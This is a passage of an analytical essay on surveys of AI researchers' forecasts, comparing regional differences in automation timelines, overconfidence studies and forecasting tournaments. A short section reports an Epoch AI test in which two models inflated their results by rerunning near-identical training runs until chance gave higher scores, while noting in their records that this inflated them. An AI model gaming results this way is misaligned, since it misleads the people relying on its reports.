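Respondents from different regions might also have the same expectations but express them with different numbers. Psychologists have compared how people in different countries use probabilities since at least the 1970s. For *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1989), Yates, Zhu and colleagues gave 29 general-knowledge questions to 62 people in Beijing and 44 in Michigan, most of them students. Participants chose one of two answers, such as whether potatoes grow best in cool or warm climates, and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Another 92 people in Japan did a similar exercise.

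The median Chinese participant's average confidence was 13 percentage points higher than their share of correct answers. This overconfidence was 7 points for the median American participant and 8 points for the median Japanese participant. Chinese participants said they were 100% sure for nearly half of their judgements, and were right in about 83% of those cases. But they were better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, so the overall accuracy of their probabilities was about the same as in the other countries.

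Yates and colleagues followed up work by Lawrence Phillips and George Wright, who had found more overconfidence among Southeast Asians than among British people. The difference appeared whether participants answered in English or in their own language, so translation is unlikely to explain it. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* reports that later research found the same pattern in China and several other Asian countries, including India but not Japan. A Chinese review, *过度自信的跨文化差异* ("Cross-cultural differences in overconfidence"), describes schooling as one possible cause. On this account, American schools train students to look for arguments against their own view, while Chinese schools put more weight on memory and tradition. If so, it would make sense for the AI surveys to record the region where respondents were educated.

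But these differences may not be stable. *Overconfidence is universal?* reports experiments with Japanese, Hong Kong Chinese and two groups of Canadians. Their overconfidence depended heavily on the topic, how much they knew about the task and whether they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers conclude that earlier comparisons of whole populations may have been misleading. AI researchers also work with probabilities far more than most students do.

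Even a reliable difference in overconfidence would not obviously produce earlier dates. Suppose two researchers both see a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years. The cautious one gives a 10% chance within 8 years and a 90% chance within 80, while the overconfident one gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 45. If people educated in Asia are more overconfident, they should give a lower chance of HLMI in the next few years and a higher chance by the end of the century, with little difference in between.

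A general habit of giving higher percentages would fit the regional gap better, as well as the finding that people educated in Asia gave higher median chances both to extremely good outcomes from HLMI and to human extinction. But Yates and colleagues measured participants' confidence in answers they had already chosen, which is weak evidence about whether people give higher chances to future events in general.

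Comparing the two answer formats would help to settle this. A habit of writing high percentages can directly affect only forecasts given as percentages, so if it causes the regional gap, the gap should be large in the probability format and small in the year format. The 2016 regression estimates a single regional effect for both formats, so it cannot test this, but the public data from 2023 would allow the comparison.

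## Whether the regional gap shrinks on familiar questions

If people fall back on local beliefs only when they know little, researchers from different regions should agree about jobs they understand well, even if they disagree about HLMI. The 2016 survey allows a rough test because some respondents forecast when it would become feasible to automate four jobs, including their own, and then all occupations. Grace and colleagues published the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this, in years from 2016, grouped by the region where respondents were educated.

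| Job | Asia | North America | Europe | North America minus Asia | North America divided by Asia | Latest region divided by earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 years | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 10.2 years | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 9.6 years | 1.31 | 1.48 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 80.0 | 14.6 years | 1.13 | 1.55 |
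| Full automation | 104.2 | 168.6 | 130.8 | 64.4 years | 1.62 | 1.62 |

### Years and ratios

The gap in years between North American and Asian forecasts mostly grows as the forecasts reach further into the future. It is less than half a year for truck drivers, about ten years for salespeople and surgeons, fifteen for AI researchers and 64 for full automation. Much of this growth is arithmetic, because the same proportional disagreement spans more years when the forecast is longer. The pattern therefore gives the cultural argument less support than it seems to, even if people know less about the distant future, as they presumably do.

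Ratios remove this effect, and in the model of borrowed beliefs the ratio shrinks as people rely more on evidence. Distance in time alone doesn't explain how much the two regions disagree, because the ratios don't rise steadily with it. The largest ratio is for retail salespeople, whom both groups expected machines to match within about twenty years, and one of the smallest is for AI researchers, whom they expected machines to match only after more than a century.

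At first look, the forecasts fit familiarity better than cultural background. Respondents knew the job of AI researcher firsthand, and the regional gap in their forecasts for it was only 13%, compared with a factor of 2.5 for HLMI. The gap was 4% for truck driving, which few of them had done for a living, though they were well placed to follow self-driving technology. It was 31% for surgeons, whose work most of them knew much less about, and 62% for all occupations together.

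Retail is a counterexample to the idea that the regional gap shrinks on familiar questions. The regions disagreed far more about salespeople than about surgeons, even though everyone has dealt with a salesperson and hardly any AI researcher has performed an operation. A defender of the familiarity view could reply that customers see only part of a salesperson's job. Shops may also differ more between countries than operating theatres do, in which case the two groups had different jobs in mind. Either explanation could be true, but with only five items it is easy to explain away one exception.

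The European forecasts are hard to explain on either view. If each region had one general belief about how fast machines advance, the regions should come in the same order for every job. But people educated in Europe gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons and the earliest for AI researchers. Someone could defend the cultural view by supposing that Europeans have one attitude to trucks and another to research, but a theory that needs a new belief for each job doesn't predict much.

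The close agreement about AI researchers holds only between North America and Asia, which is a problem for the familiarity view. When Europe is included, the latest forecast for that job is 1.55 times the earliest, a bigger difference than for truck drivers or surgeons. The agreement between North America and Asia is still some evidence for familiarity, but much weaker evidence than it seems when Europe is left out.

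### How uncertain the figures are

Grace and colleagues did not publish margins of error for these regional figures or say how many people each one is based on. In 2016, 97 people answered the question about full automation. The questions about jobs came just before it, so roughly the same people probably answered those too. If their backgrounds matched those of the whole sample, each regional figure is based on 25 to 30 people.

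The HLMI regression gives a rough idea of the margin. There, the standard error for North America compared with Asia was 0.21, with 259 answers. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so 97 answers would give about

0.21 × √(259 / 97) = 0.34

Two standard errors are then about 0.68 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2. If people disagree about jobs as much as they do about HLMI, a ratio has to reach about 2 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the retail ratio barely reaches that level. The real ratio for AI researchers could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.2. People probably disagree less about trucks, so the truck ratio may be more precise.

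The Asian figures also contradict each other. People educated in Asia forecast that machines will be able to do AI research in 109 years and every occupation in 104, but AI research is itself an occupation. Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex, noticed the opposite oddity in the results for the whole sample and asked which unlisted job could take forty years longer than AI research. The North American and European forecasts have similar gaps, of 45 and 51 years. The five-year discrepancy in the Asian forecasts is small over a century, but it is a third of the gap between North America and Asia on AI research.

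The forecast for Asia is earlier than the one for North America in all five rows. These rows don't count as five separate tests, because a few unusually optimistic people in a group of thirty could bring forward all five dates.

The agreement about trucks might also have little to do with knowledge. Both forecasts are close to ten years, which is a round number and one of the periods in the probability format. People with no real opinion who wrote "10 years" or "50%" would have produced the same agreement.

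The 2023 survey would be a much better test because it had 774 forecasts of full automation. By the same calculation, that many answers would cut the margin from a factor of 2 to about 1.3, enough to tell whether the regions disagree less about AI research than about everything else.

### Trucks and shops in 2026

Some of these dates have now passed. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, which puts the 50% date for truck drivers at about August 2026 for people educated in Asia, around January 2027 for those educated in North America, and 2029 for those educated in Europe. The date for retail salespeople was mid-2026 for Asia but is 2036 for North America.

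If someone's 50% dates are well judged, about half of the events will happen later than the dates given. The forecasts were also about feasibility, so delays caused by laws or cautious customers don't count against them. For example, California's delay in permitting tests of autonomous trucks shows little about whether the trucks work. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that two companies received the state's first permits only in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

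The trucks do work on some roads. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports that by June the American company Aurora had driven its autonomous trucks 440,000 miles and had ten driverless routes across the southern United States. A large freight carrier has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. But these are known routes in a favourable region, and in October Herger (2026), in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, still described driverless trucks on public roads as rare.

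Paxton argues that highway driving is harder to automate safely than city driving, although it seems easy because it is dull. A loaded truck needs a long distance to stop, so the system must detect hazards early, and one rare failure can kill people. A broken-down truck can also block several lanes. The law requires someone to put out flares or other warning devices, which is awkward without a driver, so Aurora has had to develop warning lights that work without one. A truck driver has many small duties like this, and a machine that handles only the highway doesn't do the whole job.

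It is harder to tell whether the trucks are cheaper. Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, as 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports, but a company that is still developing its product can lose that much even if each trip is cheap. The more relevant figure to compare with a driver's pay is the price Aurora wants to charge carriers that own their trucks and subscribe only to the driving system, which is at least $0.85 a mile. That price is a target, and Aurora plans to start moving customers to this arrangement only in 2027. The next generation of hardware should cut hardware costs by more than half. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports a goal of producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

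This mostly American evidence indicates that machines can do the central part of a truck driver's job on selected highways, but not yet the whole job everywhere. The 2016 forecasts for truck drivers therefore look reasonable, or perhaps a little early. The Asian and North American dates are about five months apart, which is too close to show which region's forecasters knew more. The European date may turn out to be the most accurate of the three.

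The retail question could separate the regions much better, since their dates are ten years apart. But a forecast depends heavily on what the respondent thinks the job includes. A salesperson may advise customers, fetch stock, fold clothes, deal with returns and watch for thieves. A website that sells shoes replaces the shop without doing most of those things. Respondents who had advice and payment in mind were forecasting something easier than those who imagined a robot working on the shop floor.

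Even a clear result on retail would be weak evidence about which group forecasts better, because either group could easily look better by luck. Suppose the North American group had given a 25% chance of automation by 2026, and the Asian group 50%. (The 25% is invented, because the published table gives only the dates by which each group expected a 50% chance.) If machines could now do the job, that would favour the Asian forecast by 2 to 1. If they couldn't, that would favour the North American forecast by 75 to 50, or 1.5 to 1.

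### The forecast about AI research

The forecasts for AI researchers put the 50% date at about 2096 for Europe, 2125 for Asia and 2140 for North America. None of these can strictly be shown wrong yet, but ten years of progress gives a good idea of how accurate they look so far.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents, AI systems that do programming work on their own, speed up the company's research. EconoTimes reports its main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

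| Work that OpenAI researchers gave to agents | Completed without human help | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October 2026 |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October 2026 |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% | August to October 2026 |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | August to October 2026 |

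These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that this choice may have changed since March. Researchers who have learned what agents are good at will see more successes even if the agents stay the same. A research job also involves more than tasks that take a few hours. Someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a result is too good to be true.

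OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas. The article also reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

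*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group, of whether AI could make a discovery from start to finish. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each, with no internet access, to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, which the two models had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. The other achieved no real improvement.

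Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and they wrote in their records that this would inflate the results. A human therefore has to check everything, which removes much of the saving. Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training still did not match it, so carrying out ideas seems to be an obstacle, as well as coming up with them.

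Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but they also call progress exceptionally fast. Later models also fall short on ordinary work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on real tasks from its own work.

Machines can't yet do the whole job of an AI researcher, but the 2016 dates look far too late. Agents now finish a good share of the tasks that take a researcher an afternoon, and their success on those tasks doubled in seven months, though better delegation may explain some of the increase. If an AI that can replace human AI researchers arrives in 2036, that will be twenty years after the survey and nine years later than Lifland and colleagues expect. The European forecast would then be 4 times as long as the actual wait, the Asian one about 5.5 times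 and the North American one about 6 times, so the error the regions shared would be far larger than the difference between them.

### Why agreement can be wrong

Alexander suggested that researchers might have put their own job last because they deal with its difficulties every day. They can list everything a machine would need to do, but they picture writing a bestseller only in broad terms. This difference between near and far thinking would make researchers from every region cautious about predicting when AI research will be automated, which would bring their forecasts closer together without making them accurate. Professional pride, which Alexander also mentions, would have the same effect.

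Someone can also know a job well without knowing how quickly machines will learn it. In 2016 an AI researcher could describe every step of designing an experiment, but had never seen a program that could write useful research code from a short request. People who rely on the same evidence will tend to agree, even if that evidence misleads them.

Mathematics seems to have followed the same pattern. One of the survey's narrow milestones was an AI that routinely proves theorems good enough for top journals and chooses the theorems itself. Many machine learning researchers prove theorems in their work, so the task was fairly familiar to them. The 31 people who forecast it gave a 50% chance of it happening within 43 years, by about 2059. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The company withdrew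 three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and choosing good theorems is a separate skill from proving them. The milestone may therefore not be complete, but the proving came more than thirty years before the forecast date.

Respondents did better on some subjects further from their own work. They gave early 2026 as the 50% date for AI writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. Chatbots could do this within a year or so of ChatGPT's release in 2022, so the forecast was about three years late. Respondents expected 20 of the survey's 32 narrow milestones within ten years, so the full list can now be scored. But Grace and colleagues don't break these milestones down by region, so scoring them from the published figures would test the whole group and not the regional gap.

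### Why an early forecast can be right by luck

People who always give early dates will look perceptive whenever progress is fast, whatever the source of their optimism. People educated in Asia gave earlier dates than people educated in North America for all five items in the table. Either general optimism or better information about AI as a whole would produce that pattern.

Even a correct date can rest on bad reasons. The 2016 survey took place during a boom in self-driving companies, and respondents everywhere had probably heard confident predictions about driverless trucks. According to Paxton, most of the truck companies of that time have since failed or given up on highways, and real signs of progress appeared only in 2026. A respondent who wrongly expected those companies to succeed within a few years could still have given a 50% date of 2026 and been nearly right.

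The order in which people expect machines to match workers in different jobs is more revealing than the dates, because general optimism shortens every forecast by a similar factor and so doesn't help anyone predict which job machines will manage first. People educated in Asia expected machines to match truck drivers and salespeople at almost the same time, while people educated in North America expected salespeople to take nearly twice as long. If driverless trucks become cheap and reliable well before machines can do a salesperson's job, the North American forecasts will have had the better order, despite their later dates. Respondents from all three regions expected machines to match surgeons decades before they match AI researchers. If machines match AI researchers first, all three groups will have had that order wrong, despite working in AI research themselves.

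## Whether opinion clusters within regions or spreads widely

The regional comparisons so far use one average forecast per region, so they don't show how closely people within a region agree. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey illustrates "large inter-subject variation" with the Asian and North American averages of 30 and 74 years, but a gap between averages doesn't measure how much individuals differ. If researchers take their forecasts from the people around them, those forecasts should cluster around each region's average. If they mostly don't, the averages can still be far apart, but most of the disagreement will be between people who studied in the same region.

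### The share of variation between regions

A standard measure splits the variation in forecasts into a part between groups and a part within them:

share between groups = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Variance is the average squared distance from an average. The share of variance between regions is 100% if regions differ but everyone within each region gives the same date, and 0% if all the regional averages are equal.

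Suppose two regions have five researchers each. In both rows below, the typical forecast is 20 years in region A and 40 in region B.

| | Region A | Region B | Share between regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 14, 17, 20, 24 and 28 years | 28, 34, 40, 48 and 57 years | 67% |
| Spread out | 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years | 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years | 11% |

The arithmetic is easiest in doublings, which treat the step from 5 to 10 years as equal to the step from 80 to 160. The regional averages are one doubling apart, so each is half a doubling from the overall average, and the variance between regions is 0.5² = 0.25. In the spread-out case, the five people in each region are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 doublings from their region's average. The variance within regions is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2, so differences between regions account for 0.25 / 2.25, or 11%, of the total variance.

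The regional averages differ by a factor of two in both cases, so the averages alone can't distinguish them. Knowing where a person studied narrows down their forecast a great deal in the clustered case but hardly helps in the spread-out case, because there the most cautious person in region A gives a later date than three of the five people in region B.

### An estimate for 2016

Grace and colleagues didn't publish this share for 2016, but their regression allows an estimate. The coefficient for North America compared with Asia was 5.03 times its standard error, a ratio known as t. In an ordinary regression, the share of the remaining variation that one coefficient accounts for is

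t² / (t² + degrees of freedom)

The degrees of freedom are the number of answers minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report 259 answers to the 2016 HLMI question before cleaning. The regression estimated nine quantities, so there were at most 250 degrees of freedom. With 250, the share is 25.4 / 275.4, or about 9%. If missing data had cut the degrees of freedom to 200, the share would be 11%.

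This figure is a rough guide, partly because the robust regression gave less weight to extreme answers. Those answers add to the spread within regions, so the real share may be lower. The figure also covers only the contrast between North America and Asia.

The published standard errors help with the second problem. Given roughly how many people came from each region, they imply that a typical respondent differed from their regional average by a factor of about 3.6 (a standard deviation of 1.28 on the logarithmic scale). The coefficients and the size of each region imply a variance between regions of about 0.21. For all regions together, the share is then

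0.21 / (0.21 + 1.28²) = 11%

Nearly nine-tenths of the disagreement in the 2016 survey was between people educated in the same region. If forecasts roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two randomly chosen researchers from the same region would typically differ by a factor of 3.4, and any two researchers in the survey by a factor of 3.7. A randomly chosen person educated in North America would give a later date than one educated in Asia about 72% of the time. This regional difference is real, but knowing where someone was educated would be a poor way to guess their view.

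#### Why the gap is still significant

In a large sample, a gap can be statistically significant and still account for very little of the variation in forecasts. Grace and colleagues plotted 2023 forecasts from 1,609 people by region. With that many people, a difference between two groups would pass the usual threshold for significance even if it accounted for only 0.25% of the variation. The repeated finding that people educated in Asia expect HLMI "significantly sooner" shows that the gap persists, but the gap may still be small compared with the disagreement within each region.

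The share for 2023 is harder to estimate. Combining the spread of year-format answers that Adamczewski reports with a rough ratio of 1.6 between everyone else's forecasts and those of people educated in Asia gives about 6%. The same split of the 2016 respondents gives about 5%. These figures are too rough to show a small change, but they show no sign that region matters less than it did in 2016, even though the gap in years has narrowed.

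#### How the estimate could understate culture

Some of the spread within regions may be noise. If many people improvise their answers, the same person might say 20 years on Monday and 50 on Thursday, which adds variation without reflecting a lasting difference in belief. If half the variance within regions in 2016 was noise, region would account for about 20% of the lasting differences.

Errors in sorting people by region also make the gap look smaller. If a tenth of each group were assigned to the wrong region, correcting this would raise the regional share from 11% to about 18%. Both corrections together would raise it to about a third. Even under these generous assumptions, two-thirds of the lasting disagreement would be between people from the same region.

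#### Two camps on full automation

Regional clusters seem more likely in forecasts of full automation of labour, because Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one group near 0% and another near 100%. The two groups might come from different parts of the world, but the split alone does not show that they do.

However, people can give very high or very low probabilities for a particular year even if their expected dates form a continuous range. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, the median respondent said 70, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 20 to 200. Someone who is fairly sure of a date around 20 years away will give a high probability for 2100, while someone who is fairly sure of 200 years will give a probability near zero. In 2016, the average date for full automation was more than a century away in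 Asia, Europe and North America, so none of these regions as a whole expected it early.

### Whether researchers know how much they disagree

Many respondents seem to have expected more agreement than this. More than half of those asked in 2016, and 44% of the 671 people Grace and colleagues asked in 2023, thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

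Under the same bell-curve assumption, the middle 44% of the 2023 forecasts ran from about 12 to 35 years, around a median of 20. Everyone who chose "not much" that year could have been right if their forecasts were the ones nearest the middle and they regarded 12 and 20 years as much the same. The 2016 answers are harder to defend because the middle half of forecasts ran from about 16 to 100 years. Neither paper reports whether the people who chose "not much" were near the middle.

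One explanation is local consensus. A researcher whose colleagues all expect HLMI in about 15 years may wrongly assume that the rest of the field does too. Such a consensus could form in a laboratory or a group of friends, but not across a whole region, because people from the same region differ too much.

The simpler explanation is that respondents didn't know how much other researchers disagreed. About a third of the 2016 respondents had barely thought about the timing of HLMI, and people who never discuss a subject have little chance to discover that others disagree. AI Impacts interprets the answers this way, remarking that researchers don't seem to be aware of how much their predictions vary. The question offered three options, none of which was "don't know", and then asked anyone who disagreed to write down why. This probably encouraged people who had no idea what other researchers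 thought to answer "not much", which was the easiest choice.

The two explanations predict different answers from people who have thought hard about HLMI. If "not much" reflects ignorance, these people should choose it less often, because they have had more chances to encounter other views. If it reflects local consensus, they might choose it just as often or more, since they have probably discussed the subject with like-minded colleagues. The surveys included questions about both thought and disagreement, so the released 2023 data may be enough to test this.

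The fall from more than half to 44% is consistent with growing awareness of disagreement after a year in which researchers argued about AI in public, but it could also be partly chance. Only 118 people answered a companion question in 2016, and if a similar number answered this one, the margin of error was about nine percentage points.

Ignorance of other people's views is a problem for the cultural explanation, because people can't easily copy a date they haven't heard. They can still absorb a general mood about technology, but each person would then have to work out a date alone, which would produce a wide spread of answers and only a modest gap between regions.

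### Whether regions are the right groups

Opinion can still cluster by something else when region accounts for a low share of the variation. Suppose that, of the ten people in the spread-out example above, the five with the earliest forecasts read the same online forum and the other five don't. Forum readership would account for 75% of the variation, while region accounts for 11%. This isn't evidence about real forums, because sorting people after seeing their answers will always produce a high share. But it does show that researchers could be following those around them quite closely without producing a high share for region.

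#### China and Japan

There are good reasons to doubt that Asia is one culture where AI is concerned. The best international evidence comes from surveys of the general public, not experts, and these mostly ask about feelings and expected effects rather than when HLMI will arrive. In 2024 the pollster Ipsos interviewed more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) describes the Japanese answers as strikingly pessimistic. They were similar to answers in several Western countries and very different from those in China. On some questions, South Koreans were also more hopeful than the Japanese.

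The contrast remained a year later. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual review by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows that in 2025 agreement with a series of statements about AI was among the highest in China and consistently among the lowest in Japan. The statements covered matters such as trust, excitement and the effect of AI on people's lives. Of all these results, the closest to a forecast of timing is that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

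If researchers absorb attitudes toward AI from the country where they studied, people educated in Japan should give later dates than people educated in China. A single regional average would then combine two opposite influences, and country would explain more of the variation in forecasts than region. This remains a guess, because the paper on the 2016 survey gives a separate forecast for China but none for Japan.

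Experts may also not share the public's view of AI. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. A 50-point gap within one country makes it risky to infer Japanese researchers' views from those of Japanese consumers.

Japanese pessimism may not be cultural either. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that a gloomy economic outlook, low trust in institutions and low use of AI all contribute. About 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30% to 55% in the other countries with comparable data. In a separate survey for 2025, more than 80% of employees in China said they used AI at work at least fairly regularly. The difference in opinion between the two countries could therefore come partly from familiarity, although the foundation's article points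 out that pessimism also gives people less reason to try AI.

Public attitudes can also change faster than deep-rooted culture should. In India, the share of people who felt nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while the share who felt excited rose by only 2. Someone who took a degree in India twenty years ago presumably came away with a different impression of AI than students there have now.

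### Beijing and the San Francisco Bay Area

Researchers' professional communities may influence their views more than the country they come from. Engineers who build large language models might be one such community, since many of them read the same papers and posts wherever they live.

*Topology of "China AI"*, a 2025 interview by the writer Afra, describes one of them, whom she calls H. He leads an open-source project at a large Chinese technology company. He starts the day on the social network X and debates on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and its risks. He uses more English at work than he did as a student in California. Afra thinks he could pass for an engineer at Anthropic or Google. He gave up the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu because he found it full of recycled opinions.

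The American researcher Nathan Lambert had a similar impression of whole companies after visiting many of the leading Chinese laboratories. In Interconnects, he compares Beijing, where rival companies are a short walk or taxi ride apart, to the Bay Area. Researchers changed employers about as readily as in the United States. Most of the developers he met relied on Anthropic's Claude to write software, even though it is nominally unavailable in China.

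Both accounts, however, describe a clear difference in views on the long-term future of AI. Lambert found that far fewer Chinese researchers had developed opinions about the economic effects or long-term social risks of their models, and that such questions often puzzled the researchers. He first attributed this to humility, then corrected the article to give more weight to an education system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. Afra goes further. When asked who in the Chinese industry really believes in artificial general intelligence, by which he means superintelligence, he could name perhaps one person, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng. He suspects that others use the term because it brings prestige and government subsidies.

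This seems to contradict the surveys, in which people educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner than people educated in North America. One possible reason is that engineers who stayed in China differ from the conference authors who left. Another is that someone can expect machines to do every job by 2045 without finding superintelligence interesting. The Bay Area also isn't typical of North America. If staff at the leading AI companies give much earlier dates than academics, as interviews with both groups suggest, then North America has some of the world's earliest forecasts as well as many of the latest, and the North American average would describe neither group well.

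The two accounts are thin evidence about forecasts, since neither records anyone's date for HLMI. Lambert was a guest who at one point visited six organisations in 36 hours, and people may have been guarded with him. A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories replied that they really were rivals, and that staff probably hadn't wanted to show this to a visitor. H is one unusually international engineer, whom Afra chose to interview partly because he could explain each country to the other. Still, the accounts suggest that people in different countries can share tools, papers and career habits without all being used to talking about where AI will lead. If so, working in the same profession may not be enough to make people's forecasts agree.

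### Copying and shared evidence

AI experts in the Bay Area may be copying each other's views. Afra describes belief in general AI there as a kind of "tribal membership", which companies emphasise when they recruit. H argues that convergent thinking becomes unavoidable because there are only three leading companies and the same people move between them. An engineer who doubts that HLMI is near may be less likely to apply or get hired, and one who is hired may stop doubting after a few years among believers.

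People in the same region may also agree because they see the same evidence. Engineers who watch the same unreleased model finish a week's work overnight will probably all shorten their forecasts, even if they never discuss them, just as doctors who read the same scan tend to agree.

H's own story could support either side. In late 2023 he thought DeepSeek was doing something fundamentally different, while his colleagues dismissed the company as "just another scam". He shared his opinion with someone on another continent, a pseudonymous Russian writer living in Argentina whom he knew through LessWrong. He may have picked up the idea from the writer, or they may both have recognised good work. DeepSeek's later success favours the second explanation, though people tend to remember the predictions they got right.

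Whether members copy or share evidence affects how much a survey gains from asking more of them. Suppose a community accounts for a share s of the variation in forecasts, and that this shared part is simply error. Then n members are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

independent forecasters. With s at 11%, the estimate for regions in 2016, two people are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth about 8. Wiblin's worry that a second American adds little to the first is therefore exaggerated, though it would be reasonable about the hundredth. In a close community where s was 50%, a hundred members would be worth only two. But if the shared part comes from good evidence that outsiders lack, this discount is a mistake, and the community's agreement is a reason to listen to it.

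Asking engineers about milestones that nobody in their community discusses would help to show whether they agree because they copy each other or because they share evidence or a forecasting method. If they copy each other, they should agree about famous questions, such as when HLMI will arrive, but disagree about obscure ones, such as when a robot will be able to wire a house. If they share evidence or a method, they should agree about both to a similar degree. Comparing public statements with anonymous answers would instead test whether people believe what they say in front of colleagues.

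The two explanations are also hard to separate completely, because a community influences which evidence its members see. Someone who reads LessWrong but not Zhihu will see some arguments every day and others hardly ever. Even if they judge each argument entirely on its merits, their forecast will depend partly on what they read.

Chinese and American engineers offer a more natural comparison. Many of them use the same tools and read the same papers, but if Lambert and H are right, they talk about the future of AI very differently. If engineers in Beijing and San Francisco gave similar dates, that would suggest that shared evidence affects their forecasts more than local conversation does. A large difference would suggest that local conversation has an influence, though some of the difference could come from unreleased models that only staff at the American companies can use.

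## Whether shared information brings forecasters together

If forecasters disagree because they have seen different things, showing them the same material and giving them time to argue should bring their dates closer. Organisers have tried this in a large tournament and a smaller collaboration. Researchers have also gone back to the same forecasters months or years later, after they had all watched AI change.

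Agreement after a discussion can be misleading, because people may change their forecasts to avoid being the odd one out rather than because they have learned something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the Delphi method as a way to reach consensus through rounds of anonymous feedback. Anonymity reduces the social pressure, since a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without either knowing who the other is. But someone who learns that most of the group said 2045 may still shift their forecast towards 2045, and it is hard to tell whether they are giving in to pressure or sensibly treating other people's opinions as evidence.

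Continued disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because people can accept the same facts and weigh them differently. In a 2022 tournament, some participants argued that recent progress in AI was impressive enough to justify early dates. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the last few years, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). Both sides could examine the same language models, and seeing more of them wouldn't settle how many years of past progress a forecaster should consider.

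### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. The experts specialised in several kinds of risk, including nuclear war and disease, and only some worked on AI. Participants wrote their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

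One question was when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. This "advanced AI" is much easier to achieve than HLMI, since it doesn't need to wire a house or cost less than a human worker.

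| Group | People who answered | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23 or 24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

Counted from 2022, the superforecasters expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as the experts did. But the dates by which the superforecasters saw a 5% chance and a 95% chance are 85 years apart, about six times the 14-year gap between the two groups. Each group's date was well within the range the other thought possible. The experts' date is also not very reliable, because about three-quarters of the experts in the tournament didn't answer this question.

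The discussion affected the two groups differently. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' dates, measured by standard deviation, fell by 38% over the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. The superforecasters' convergence fits the familiarity view, since generalists probably had more to learn about AI. But they also worked in teams and may have been reluctant to stand out.

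The AI experts' divergence could come from a single person changing their forecast. Suppose nine people give dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2043, 2046, 2050, 2055, 2065 and 2080. If the person who said 2080 changes to 2100 and the others keep their dates, the standard deviation rises by 35%.

Hadshar doesn't say how far apart the two groups' dates were at the start, so it is unclear whether the discussion narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views on the chances of extinction and other catastrophes. They say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically sifting the evidence. It makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the answer to a question is so far off that it is unlikely to embarrass them.

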